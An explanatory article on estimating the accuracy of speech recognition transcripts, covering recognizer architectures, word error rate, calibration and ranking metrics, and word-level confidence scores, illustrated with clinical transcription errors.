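# Estimating the quality of speech recognition output to catch unreliable or manipulated transcriptions

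## How speech recognizers fail, and what a quality estimate adds

A speech recognizer is a program that turns recorded speech into text. Quality estimation predicts how accurate that text is when there is no correct version to compare it with. Estimates are needed because recognizers return words for nearly any sound, and a wrong word looks the same on the page as a right one. With a usable estimate, a hospital or captioning service can have a person check only the doubtful passages. Estimates might also help detect recordings altered to make the recognizer return a false transcript, although estimates that work on ordinary noise can fail on these recordings.

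Amazon Medical Transcribe, a commercial recognizer for clinical speech, transcribed a surgeon's advice that a patient going home exercise up to 150 minutes per week as "15 minutes per week". The error is easy to miss because the sentence is grammatical, contains only real words and is something a cautious doctor might conceivably write. O’Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report this example in *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function*. They recorded one speaker reading 100 published surgical case reports and ran the recordings through eight transcription systems. In another error, 300 mg of aspirin became 75 mg, which is also a normal dose, but for a different purpose. Depending on the system, between 30% and 68% of transcripts contained at least one error that changed the clinical meaning, could affect care and was not obvious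 at first sight. The researchers expect the systems to do worse in busy clinics than they did with one speaker in a controlled room.

One of the eight systems comes close to testing whether a sufficiently good reader could spot these errors from the text alone. In it, GPT-5 corrected another recognizer's output without access to the audio. It resolved 51 of 89 clinically significant errors, left 38 and introduced 4. It changed the non-existent "flucocytosine" to flucloxacillin, since the surrounding text named the infection, but left "6%" where the speaker had read "60%". The case reports were public, so GPT-5 may have seen the original wording in training, yet it still missed errors in numbers. When two values both fit the sentence, the evidence for which one was spoken is in the audio or the recognizer's own computations, not in the finished text.

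### From sound to tokens

A recognizer first cuts the audio into frames, slices a few hundredths of a second long. A neural network called the encoder turns the frames into a shorter series of vectors that describe the sound. The encoder of *ParaASR* (2026), for example, produces one vector for every 80 milliseconds, so a half-second word covers about six vectors and half an hour of speech produces 22,500. The recognizer then uses these vectors to compute, at each step, a probability distribution over tokens, which are the characters or word pieces in its vocabulary. The distribution assigns each token a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1.

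Decoding is the choice of a text from these distributions. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step; beam search carries several partial transcripts forward and keeps the best-scoring ones. Suppose the distribution at one step gives "fifteen" 0.52 and "fifty" 0.45. The transcript reads "fifteen", and the 0.45 is gone unless some other part of the program stored it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, trace many fluent but wrong transcripts to this forced choice. The acoustic evidence is weak, and the recognizer outputs a word anyway, because an ordinary vocabulary has no entry for "unclear". (They added one to Whisper, OpenAI's open recognizer.)

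### Four designs and the numbers they leave behind

Current recognizers differ mostly in what follows the encoder. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) sorts them into four groups, and the same groups appear among the 86 models that the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) listed in March 2026. The difference matters for quality estimation because each design computes different probabilities while producing text.

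**CTC**, short for connectionist temporal classification, gives one distribution per encoder step, over the tokens plus a "blank" that stands for no output. A path is one choice per step. To read a path, the program merges repeated tokens and then drops the blanks. With three steps, five paths spell "at": *aat*, *att*, *_at*, *a_t* and *at_*. The probability of a text $y$ given the audio $x$ is the sum over all paths $q$ that collapse to it:

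$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{q \to y} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(q_t \mid x)$$

In CTC, no factor in the product depends on the tokens chosen at other steps. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) reports that this independence assumption is the most criticized feature of CTC, since it leaves the recognizer without an explicit model of which words follow which. The assumption is useful for scoring, though, because the score for "fifteen" reflects mainly the sound, and the preceding words of the transcript cannot raise it. Language still has some influence, because modern encoders use the whole recording and pick up some regularities of language from it. A word also spans several steps, many of them blank, so someone has to choose a rule for combining their scores.

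A **transducer** adds a second network that reads the tokens output so far. *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014) describes this network as acting as a language model. The transducer produces a distribution over possible tokens for every pair of audio step and text position. A token's probability therefore depends on both the audio and the preceding text, but it is still tied to a specific moment in the recording, which helps a person find and replay that moment.

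An **attention encoder-decoder**, the design of Whisper, gives up the step-by-step walk through the audio. The decoder produces one token at a time, and for each it weighs the whole encoded recording together with the tokens already written:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

This is convenient because every token in the transcript comes with exactly one probability. But that probability depends on earlier tokens, so once the transcript has "minutes per", the word "week" is likely whatever the speaker said. The formula also doesn't require the decoder to account for all the audio, so the decoder can skip speech or produce hallucinations, which are fluent text that corresponds to nothing in the recording.

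In an **audio language model**, the decoder is a large language model that developers first trained on text. *FireRedASR2S* (2026) shows the usual design: an audio encoder, a light adapter that maps the encoder's output into the language model's input space, and the language model, which predicts the transcript token by token. The token probabilities have the same form as Whisper's, but the decoder has been trained on much more text, so a high probability probably reflects plausible wording even more often.

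Accuracy alone does not settle which design to use, because two recognizers with nearly equal accuracy can give an estimator quite different information. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) puts either a single CTC layer or a Transformer decoder, of the kind language models use, on top of the same sort of encoder. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* measured one such pair before any further training and found character error rates of 28.5% and 27.8%. CTC models also remain competitive. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) reports one with 470 million parameters that is only 0.7% behind the top model in its comparison, a speech language model. When a commercial service returns only text, however, an estimator cannot use the recognizer's internal numbers and has only the audio and the transcript.

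### Counting errors

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate, or WER. A program aligns the transcript with the reference transcript, the correct text that a person made, and finds the smallest number of edits between the two:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of substituted words, $D$ the number deleted, $I$ the number inserted and $N$ the number of words in the reference. Suppose the reference is "you should not take more than two tablets a day" and the recognizer returns "you should take more than ten tablets in a day". It deleted "not", substituted "ten" for "two" and inserted "in". That is three errors against a ten-word reference, so the WER is 30%. The WER can exceed 100% because insertions add errors without increasing $N$.

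The total number of errors is well defined, but the split into types is not always. If the speaker said "do not drive" and the transcript has "do drive home", one alignment finds a deletion and an insertion and another finds two substitutions, for a total of two errors either way. Von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, therefore warn against inferring causes from the counts of each type. They also point out that a missing filler word does little harm while a missing negation can alter the meaning, as the tablet example shows, yet the WER counts each as one error.

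On the surgical recordings, Heidi-Health, a commercial scribe, had a median WER of 5.4% and serious errors in 54% of its transcripts, while Whisper had 11.7% and 44%. With 100 transcripts each, the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the difference in serious errors could be chance, but Whisper's WER was twice as high and its rate of serious errors clearly was not. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed only the noise. They transcribed 272 simulated consultations with Whisper at several noise levels and had a fixed language model write structured notes from the transcripts. Steady background noise raised the WER by as little as 0.71 percentage points while the share of unsafe notes nearly doubled from 13.6%. GPT-5.2 graded the notes against facts that physicians had checked, so the exact share depends on a model's judgement. The errors themselves are clear without a grader.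 "Two hours" of intense pain became "two days", and a patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs could now manage three or four steps.

Speech recognizers can also delete words. In an example from *WER is Unaware* (2025), a patient tells the doctor that an eye is "not painful, just a bit gritty", but the transcript has only "painful", with nothing to show that five words are missing. A method that scores each word of the transcript gives no score to the missing words.

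### Confidence, quality and attack detection

Three jobs go by similar names, and a system that does one of them well may be useless at another.

Confidence scoring uses the recognizer's own probabilities to estimate how likely a word or transcript is to be correct. Quality estimation predicts how good the transcript is, often as a WER, from whatever signals are available. These can be the recognizer's internals or, without access to them, the noise level, the speaking rate or the fluency of the text. Attack detection checks whether someone deliberately altered the audio, whether or not the transcript is correct.

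An adversarial example is a clip whose waveform an attacker has changed, barely audibly, so that the recognizer transcribes it wrongly. For instance, a person says "what is the weather tomorrow" and a voice assistant transcribes "open the garage door". One way to make such a clip is to change the sound little by little until the recognizer gives the attacker's sentence a high probability. Confidence scores come from that same probability, so a more effective attack gives the wrong transcript a higher confidence score. The true word error rate here is 80%, which a perfect quality estimator would return. A real estimator trained on noisy rooms and mumbling speakers may well rate the transcript as reliable, because the audio is clean and the command is grammatical, and only a detector built for tampering checks for the manipulation itself.

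A phone call from a railway platform can have low recognizer confidence and a high word error rate even though nobody has tampered with the audio. An attack detector that flags the call is wrong, although withholding the transcript is sensible. A recognizer can also transcribe an altered clip correctly, in which case the attack detector should flag the clip but the quality estimator should not.

Confidence scoring is the oldest of these tasks in the speech literature discussed here. Around 2000, recognizers kept a lattice, a network of competing word sequences with their probabilities, and researchers computed a word's posterior probability by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that had the word in that place. *A comparison of word graph and n-best list based confidence measures* (Wessel, Macherey and Ney, 1999) found that such posteriors clearly beat non-probabilistic measures,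 and Evermann and Woodland (2000) used decision trees to turn them into more robust confidence scores. *Finding consensus in speech recognition* (Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, 2000) showed why word-level probabilities matter with a recording of someone saying "I'm doing fine". The most probable whole sentence, at 0.16, was "I do inside", with every word wrong, while picking the word with the highest posterior in each place gave "by doing fine", with one error. These methods all need access to the recognizer's internals. *Quality Estimation for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Negri, Turchi and colleagues, 2014) set out the task for cases without that access, such as online captions of unknown origin. It predicted the WER of single utterances in TED talks from 68 features, 52 of which don't depend on the recognizer's internals. In the easiest test, predictions from those 52 features differed from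 the true WER by 15.2 percentage points on average, compared with 19.8 for always guessing the mean of the training data. The internal features alone gave an average error of 12.1 points, and adding the other 52 reduced it to 11.6, which is still coarse for a single sentence.

### The safeguard as a chain

A quality score protects people only if it leads to action. The system transcribes the audio, scores the transcript, compares the score with a threshold, and acts on the result. Suppose that, in the dictated exercise advice, the recognizer gave "15" a confidence of 0.55 and the hospital flags every word below 0.8. The software highlights the figure and plays the two seconds of sound around it, and the surgeon corrects it to 150.

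Any step in this chain can fail. If the recognizer gives the wrong number a confidence of 0.95, the software leaves it unmarked. A threshold of 0.99 might highlight half the note, and busy people soon stop looking at highlights. If the software highlights the "15" without playing the audio, the surgeon sees a plausible number and may leave it. The right action also depends on the use. Negri and colleagues list three possible actions: asking a speaker to repeat, sending a transcript for manual revision, and choosing among the outputs of several recognizers. Asking for a repeat suits a mumbled request to a voice assistant, but it gives a suspected attacker another try, so an attack detector usually needs its own threshold and its own action, such as refusing the command.

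Human review can remove most recognition errors, at least in clinical dictation. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, from 2018, followed 217 dictated notes at two health care organizations. The error rate fell from 7.4% in the recognizer's output to 0.4% after professional transcriptionists edited the notes, and to 0.3% in the versions physicians signed. The errors that remained after the transcriptionists' editing were somewhat more serious on average, with 8.9% clinically significant, compared with 5.7% before. But the transcriptionists went through every note. With a quality estimate as a safeguard, people check only the output that scores below a threshold, so they can't correct errors in the rest.

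## Choosing what to predict and how to measure the estimator

Anyone who builds a quality estimator has to decide what its score should mean. A score of 0.9 could mean that one word has a 90% chance of being right, that about 90% of the words in a sentence are right, or that the whole sentence has a 90% chance of being usable. An estimator that predicts one of these well can predict the others poorly, and each kind of prediction needs its own evaluation method.

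### What to predict

In most confidence research, the estimator predicts whether each word of the transcript is right. To make training labels, a program aligns the transcript with the reference transcript, as it does for the WER, and labels each matching word 1 and each substituted or inserted word 0. In an example from *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2020), the reference is "A B C D" and the transcript is "A C C D", so the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1.

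Labeling whole words is safer than labeling tokens. A recognizer can build "morning" from "mor" and "ning" or from "morn" and "ing". If the reference uses one split and the transcript uses the other, the alignment counts two errors in a correct word. Qiu, Li and colleagues therefore trained their estimator on word labels in *Learning Word-Level Confidence for Subword End-to-End ASR* (2021). *TeLeS* (2024) replaces the 0-or-1 label with a similarity score, so a near miss counts as partly right. That may suit a search engine, but in a prescription it would give partial credit for transcribing "fifty" as "fifteen" because the spellings are similar, even though the error in dose is large.

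Words that the recognizer left out get no label, so Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, exclude deletions, as does most work on confidence. Ali and Renals (2018), in *Word Error Rate Estimation for Speech Recognition*, tested a recognizer on three hours of Arabic broadcasts, and about 2,600 of its 5,700 errors were deletions, so even a perfect word scorer would have found only a little over half of the errors. An estimator for missing words needs a separate label, such as whether the speaker said anything between two neighbouring words of the transcript.

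The WER of an utterance covers all three kinds of error but doesn't show where they occur. Ali and Renals predict the number of errors and the number of words actually spoken, then divide the first by the second. Because they keep the counts separate, they can also total each one over a whole programme to estimate its WER.

A fourth target is a yes-or-no label for whether the transcript of a whole utterance is usable as it stands. The WER does not measure this. *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running Whisper on Dutch children's speech. When the children read aloud, the WER was 16.7%, but 56.2% of the utterances contained at least one error. In dialogue, the WER was more than twice as high, at 37.8%, while slightly fewer utterances, 52.6%, had an error. Lathouwers and colleagues count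 an utterance as reliable only if it has no errors. A hospital could instead define "usable" as having no error that affects care, which is closer to what it wants to know, but clinicians would then have to label the training examples.

### Which use needs which target

A voice assistant either carries out a command or doesn't, so it needs a single judgment of the whole utterance. Ideally the label would record whether the transcript leads to the right action, because an assistant that misses the "please" in "please open the garage door" should still open the door. Qiu and colleagues tested a related decision on voice searches. A recognizer on the phone transcribed each search, and if the average word confidence was below 0.85, the audio went to a server whose recognizer was better at rare names.

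Medical notes need a score for each word, because a doctor has to know which figures to check by replaying the audio. A predicted WER of 0.5% for a 200-word note amounts to one expected error, but that error could be in the dose. Notes also need an estimate of missing words, to catch errors such as a dropped "not".

For captions, the choice of what to predict depends on whether anyone has time to correct them. An editor working on a recorded programme can use the predicted WER of each segment to decide where to start, and word scores to find the errors within a segment. *Pisets* (2026) marks each word in transcripts of lectures and interviews as certain or uncertain. With live captions, the only choice may be to show or withhold a line, so a yes-or-no target makes more sense.

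Developers also use quality scores to select training data. They run a recognizer on recordings that nobody has transcribed, keep the transcripts that are probably right and train on those. The unit is again the utterance, but wrongly rejecting one matters little when there are thousands more. Lathouwers and colleagues could therefore use a very strict rule for read speech, keeping an utterance only if the transcripts from two versions of Whisper matched each other and the text the child was supposed to read. The rule kept 26.6% of the Dutch utterances, and 1.7% of those contained an error.

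### Two scorers and ten words

Which of two confidence scorers is better can depend on the measure. Suppose a transcript has ten words, two of them wrong. Scorer A gives every word a confidence of 0.95. Scorer B gives the eight right words 0.6 and the two wrong words 0.5. Scorer A's scores are closer to the truth on average, but they can't help find the errors because they are the same for every word. Scorer B rates the right words far too low, but a threshold of 0.55 separates them from the wrong ones.

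Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of words that are right. Out of 100 words with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure it with the expected calibration error, or ECE. A program sorts the $n$ words by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width and compares, in each bin $B_m$, the share of right words with the average confidence:

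$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

All of Scorer A's words fall into one bin, where the average confidence is 0.95 and the share of right words is 0.8, so its ECE is 0.15. With ten bins, each including its upper edge, Scorer B's two values fall into separate bins. The gap is 0.4 for the right words and 0.5 for the wrong words, so Scorer B's ECE is $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.42$.

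ECE depends on how the scores are binned. With five bins instead of ten, 0.5 and 0.6 share a bin, the errors partly cancel, and Scorer B's ECE falls to 0.22 although none of its scores has changed. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) uses 10 bins, *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) uses 50, and Jia and Van hamme let the data determine the number and width of the bins. Comparing ECEs from different papers is therefore risky.

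The maximum calibration error, or MCE, is the largest gap in any bin:

$$\text{MCE} = \max_{m} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error (MCE) for high-risk uses. Suppose 980 of 1,000 words sit in the top bin, with a gap of half a percentage point between confidence and accuracy, while the other 20 have an average confidence of 0.75 and only 8 of them are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is about 1.2%, which looks excellent, but the MCE is 35%. Those 20 words may well be the ones whose acceptance depends on where the threshold is set, which is why Jia and Van hamme emphasize the MCE. However, a bin with very few words can show a large gap by chance, so the MCE means little without the number of words in the worst bin.

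Normalized cross-entropy, or NCE, compares the scores with the least informative sensible guess, which is to give every word the average share of right words. NIST's *A Tutorial introduction to the ideas behind Normalized cross-entropy*, from the US standards institute, sets out the calculation. If $r$ of $n$ words are right, $p = r/n$, and $c_w$ is the confidence in word $w$, then

$$H_{\max} = -r \log_2 p - (n-r) \log_2 (1-p)$$

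$$\text{NCE} = \frac{H_{\max} + \sum_{\text{right } w} \log_2 c_w + \sum_{\text{wrong } w} \log_2 (1 - c_w)}{H_{\max}}$$

The NCE is 1 for perfect scores and 0 for the constant guess $p$, and it has no lower limit. In the example, $H_{\max}$ is 7.22 bits. The two sums add up to −9.24 bits for Scorer A and −7.90 bits for Scorer B, so the NCE is about −0.28 for A and −0.09 for B. By this measure, both are worse than a scorer that gives every word 0.8.

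A single overconfident mistake can make the NCE strongly negative. NIST's scoring program replaces a confidence of 1 with 0.9999999, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, but a wrong word with that score still incurs a penalty of 23 bits. If the other nine scores were perfect, the NCE would be about −2.2 and the ECE only 0.10. However, Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, point out that NCE favours overconfident methods when the WER is low. This is presumably because right words make up most of the sum, and any method that spreads their scores out, as Scorer B does, is penalised for each one.

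AUROC measures ranking alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right word scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong word, with a tie counting as half. For $r$ right words with confidences $c_i$ and $n-r$ wrong words with confidences $c_j$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{r(n-r)} \sum_{\text{right } i} \; \sum_{\text{wrong } j} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \right)$$

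The example has 16 such pairs. Scorer A ties on all of them and gets 0.5, and Scorer B orders all of them correctly and gets 1.

The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR, also depends only on the order. For a safeguard the errors should be the positive class. Recall is then the share of wrong words that the estimator flags, and precision is the share of flagged words that are wrong. Lowering the bar step by step, from the least confident word to the most confident, gives pairs of precision $P_k$ and recall $R_k$, and the area is

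$$\text{AUPR} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1}) \, P_k$$

Scorer A can only flag all ten words or none, so its area is 0.2, the share of wrong words. Scorer B gets 1.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B | A moved to 0.8 | B moved to 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (ten bins) | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.01 |
| MCE (ten bins) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.01 |
| NCE | −0.28 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
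| AUPR, errors positive | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

### Ranking and calibration are separate

The last two columns show the results of relabelling the scores without changing their order. Scorer A becomes perfectly calibrated but remains useless for finding errors, while Scorer B becomes nearly perfect on every measure. So a team with some recordings and reference transcripts can often repair bad calibration afterwards, but it can't fix a poor ranking this way.

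Li and colleagues saw this with a real recognizer. On the harder half of a set of audiobook recordings, the recognizer's raw token probabilities had an NCE of 0.131, while a small network trained to predict correctness had an NCE of only 0.019. But the network ranked tokens better, with an AUPR of 0.958 against 0.912 (here with correct tokens as the positive class). The researchers then fitted an order-preserving curve to each set of scores on separate recordings. The AUPR stayed the same, while the NCE rose to 0.172 for the raw probabilities and 0.275 for the network. Choosing by NCE before this step would have favored the raw probabilities, which were worse on both measures after it.

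Jia and Van hamme report the reverse case for word scores. The raw probabilities ranked words better than their trained module, with an AUROC of 0.931 against 0.899, but were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 1.67% against 0.35%. They argue that calibration matters more when a fixed threshold decides what happens. That is reasonable, but they did not remap the raw probabilities before comparing them with the module. Remapping them with an order-preserving curve might have closed much of the calibration gap while keeping the better ranking.

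Ranking is enough when the amount of work is fixed. A caption editor with one hour takes the segments with the worst scores, and a developer who wants the best third of the recordings takes the top third, whatever the scores are. Calibration matters when the decision depends on the value of the score. If a hospital judges that an uncorrected error is 50 times as bad as having to check a word, it should check every word with more than a 2% chance of being wrong, which works only if words scored 0.98 are right 98% of the time. With a threshold of 0.8, Scorer A would flag nothing and Scorer B would flag all ten words.

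A team doesn't need calibrated scores if it chooses its threshold on its own recordings, as the 0.55 for Scorer B shows. But this works only while a given score keeps corresponding to the same chance that a word is correct. When Jia and Van hamme moved from audiobooks to volunteers' recordings without retraining, the expected calibration error of the raw word probabilities rose from 1.67% to 23.84%, so a threshold chosen on the audiobooks would have corresponded to a quite different chance on the volunteers' recordings.

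### When most words are right

If 5% of the words in a transcript are wrong, an estimator that labels every word correct is 95% accurate but catches no errors. Accuracy is therefore nearly worthless as a measure here, and some better measures have the same problem to a lesser degree.

Laptev and Ginsburg computed the AUPR both ways. For a CTC recognizer on clean audiobooks, with correct words as the positive class, scores based on the highest token probability reached 99.4% and the best of their new methods reached 99.6%. With errors as the positive class, the same two methods reached 14.6% and 36.5%. The second pair of figures shows that errors are still hard to find and that the new method is much better at finding them.

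AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, but it can make an estimator look more practical than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 words are wrong, and a threshold catches 16 of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. That is a good point on the ROC curve, but the threshold also flags 49 of the 980 correct words, so about three out of four flagged words are correct.

The AUPR for errors can also mislead, because its chance level is the share of wrong words, which rises as the recognizer gets worse. Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, scored the same recognizer in the same way on several datasets. On clean audiobooks, with a WER of 2.7%, the AUPR for errors was 21.6% and the AUROC 82.4%. On volunteers' recordings, with a WER of 28.6%, the AUPR rose to 49.0% while the AUROC fell to 64.8%.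 The estimator was worse at telling right words from wrong ones on the volunteers' recordings, but the AUPR more than doubled because errors were much more common. A fair comparison of confidence methods therefore needs the same transcripts, and Oneață and colleagues conclude that comparing them across datasets is impossible.

The area under a curve also doesn't show where on the curve the mistakes are. Li and colleagues found that the raw probabilities had an AUPR of 0.976 for correct tokens on clean speech, even though some of the most confident tokens were wrong. When they kept only the utterances above a very high threshold, the WER of those utterances rose sharply instead of falling. Only this top end matters for selecting training data, so plotting the WER of the retained utterances at each threshold is better than relying on the area.

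### Measuring a predicted error rate

When the target is the WER of an utterance, there is no right or wrong label to rank, and the usual measures are the root mean square error and the correlation. For $n$ utterances with true WER $w_i$ and predicted WER $\hat{w}_i$, and with $\bar{w}$ and $\bar{\hat{w}}$ as their averages:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} (\hat{w}_i - w_i)^2} \qquad\quad r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{w}_i - \bar{\hat{w}})(w_i - \bar{w})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{w}_i - \bar{\hat{w}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i - \bar{w})^2}}$$

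An estimator can rank utterances correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If three utterances have WERs of 5%, 10% and 30% and the estimator predicts 25%, 30% and 50%, the correlation is 1 but the RMSE is 20 percentage points. An editor could use these predictions to decide which utterance to check first. But a broadcaster that rejects any utterance with a predicted WER above 20% would reject all three, although two have actual WERs below that limit.

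A single wrong word changes the true WER much more in a short utterance than in a long one. If someone says "yes" and the recognizer returns "yet", the WER is 100%, while the same error in a 20-word sentence gives a WER of 5%. The overall WER also depends on the averaging method. For a 90-word dictation without errors and ten one-word commands, five of them misrecognized, pooling all the words gives a WER of 5%, while averaging the eleven WERs gives 45%.

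Insertions can push WER far above 100%. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) reports a recording on which Whisper got stuck repeating itself and reached a word accuracy of −2,061%, which is a WER of 2,161%. If an estimator is off by 5 points on 999 utterances and by 2,150 points on one like that, its RMSE is 68 points, although its median error is still 5. One remedy is to report the median alongside the RMSE. Another is to predict the match error rate, which adds the inserted words to the denominator and so cannot exceed 100%.

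Some teams score an utterance by averaging its word confidences, but missing words then distort any comparison of that score with WER. In the earlier example where "not painful, just a bit gritty" became "painful", every word in the transcript is right, yet the WER is 83%. Qiu and colleagues compared their averages with both the share of transcribed words that were right and 1 − WER. On voice searches, their best estimator had an RMSE of 0.127 against the first and 0.204 against the second. They consider the first figure a better test because the estimator doesn't try to predict deletions, but users are affected by deletions too. *Accurate and Reliable Confidence Estimation Based on Non-Autoregressive End-to-End Speech Recognition System* (2023) similarly uses calibration error to compare each utterance's average token confidence with its character error rate. For very long recordings, a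 single score gives little indication of where the errors are, and *Word-level confidence estimation for RNN transducers* (2021) leaves out utterance measures because its recordings last from 15 minutes to an hour.

Finally, an estimate for a whole collection can be good even when the estimates for its sentences are bad, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Ali and Renals built two estimators, one that used numbers from inside the recognizer and one that didn't. The estimator without internal numbers came closer to the test set's true WER of 28.5%, giving 30.3% where the other gave 25.3%. But its RMSE on single sentences was 35.0 points, compared with 16.9 for the other. It would be good enough for checking whether a recognizer suits a broadcaster's programmes, but anyone using it to choose which sentences to correct would often choose the wrong ones.

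## Getting a confidence score from inside the recognizer

The cheapest confidence score is a number the recognizer has already computed. At each step the network gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score $s_v$, and a function called softmax turns these scores into the probabilities used for decoding:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

The recognizer's probability for each token in the transcript serves as that token's confidence score. With greedy decoding, this is the highest probability at that step. Papers call this score softmax confidence and use it as the baseline for more computationally demanding methods. It needs no training and almost no computation, but it scores tokens, while most uses need scores for words.

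### From tokens to words

Suppose a recognizer builds "amoxicillin" from the tokens "am", "oxi" and "cillin", with probabilities of 0.97, 0.62 and 0.99. Most of the remaining probability at the second step went to "pi", which would have produced "ampicillin", a different antibiotic. There are three common ways to get a word score:

| Rule | Calculation | Word score |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.97 × 0.62 × 0.99 | 0.60 |
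| Minimum | smallest of the three | 0.62 |
| Mean | (0.97 + 0.62 + 0.99) / 3 | 0.86 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the product and the minimum flag the word, but the mean does not, because the two high-confidence tokens keep the average above the threshold despite the doubtful one.

The product also lowers the scores of long words. A word of six tokens at 0.95 each scores 0.74, compared with 0.95 for a word of one such token. This can help, because long words are wrong more often. The CTC recognizer that Laptev and Ginsburg tested on clean audiobooks had an error rate of 1.1% on words of one or two tokens and 5.5% on words of more than six.

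No rule is best in every case, but the mean has the weakest record for raw probabilities. Oneață and colleagues found the product and the minimum significantly better than the mean across their four datasets. The gap was widest on volunteers' recordings, where the AUROC was 64.8% for the product and 60.9% for the mean, and there was no gap on TED talks. *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025) found that the minimum worked best for Whisper. Jia and Van hamme use the mean because it doesn't depend on word length, so their baseline for words may be weaker than necessary.

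For CTC, Laptev and Ginsburg drop the blank steps, combine the scores of each token's remaining steps, and then combine the token scores with the same rule. They also note that none of the three rules helps much to distinguish right words from wrong ones. That requires a better score for each step.

### Using the whole distribution

Softmax confidence is the highest token probability at a step, so it doesn't reflect how the remaining probability is distributed. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.6 at two steps. At the first step, one other token has the remaining 0.4, and at the second, forty other tokens have 0.01 each. The second step looks much less certain, yet softmax confidence is 0.6 for both.

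Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

It is 0 when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln V$, when all $V$ tokens are equally likely. In the example it is 0.67 at the first step and 2.15 at the second. To get a confidence between 0 and 1, one can compute $1 - H/\ln V$. With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, however, this gives 0.90 and 0.69, which is generous for a step that is close to a coin toss. Laptev and Ginsburg use an exponential instead:

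$$F(p) = \frac{e^{-H(p)} - e^{-H_{\max}}}{1 - e^{-H_{\max}}}$$

The two steps now get 0.51 and 0.12.

They also replace the ordinary entropy with Tsallis entropy, which has an adjustable parameter $\alpha$:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{\sum_v p_v^{\alpha} - 1}{1 - \alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary entropy. When $\alpha$ is below 1, small probabilities count for more, which helps when a recognizer gives nearly all the probability to its first choice. For example, if the top token has probability 0.98 and one other token has 0.02, the exponential score is 0.91 with ordinary entropy but 0.67 with $\alpha = 1/3$.

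Laptev and Ginsburg recommend setting $\alpha = 1/3$ and taking the minimum over a word's tokens. They report that this is 1.5 to 4 times better at finding wrong words than the product of the highest probabilities, measured by the AUPR for errors. For the CTC recognizer on the harder audiobooks, the AUPR rose from 32.4% to 47.0%.

The method worsens calibration because it also lowers the scores of many correct words. On the same audiobooks, the recommended score for a transducer had an ECE of 29% and an NCE of −2.22. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, without the exponential, gave the same ranking and an ECE of only 2.9%. But it put nearly all the scores close to 1, where a small change in the threshold flags many more words. The recommended score is therefore useful mainly for ranking words.

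### Why recognizers are overconfident

Laptev and Ginsburg call a recognizer overconfident when the median probability of its wrong predictions is above 0.9, which they say is typical of CTC and transducer models that have trained for too long. The usual training method encourages overconfidence. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the right token's probability, so it keeps shrinking as that probability approaches 1, even when the token already ranks first. A large network can fit its training recordings almost perfectly this way, and its probabilities then stay close to 1 on new recordings, where it makes more mistakes.

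Recognizers with a decoder have a further problem because the decoder usually receives the correct preceding tokens in training (teacher forcing) but its own output in use. After a wrong "pi", it can still give "cillin" a probability close to 1, so a wrong word can consist mostly of high-probability tokens. Qiu and colleagues note that training methods such as setting the target probability slightly below 1, or sometimes feeding the decoder its own output, make the probabilities less extreme. Even then, the probabilities don't track word accuracy well.

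Softmax also compares tokens only with one another. Raw scores of 20 and 15 give the top token a probability of 0.993, and so do scores of −10 and −15. If noise makes every token a poor match, one that matches slightly better than the rest can still get a high probability.

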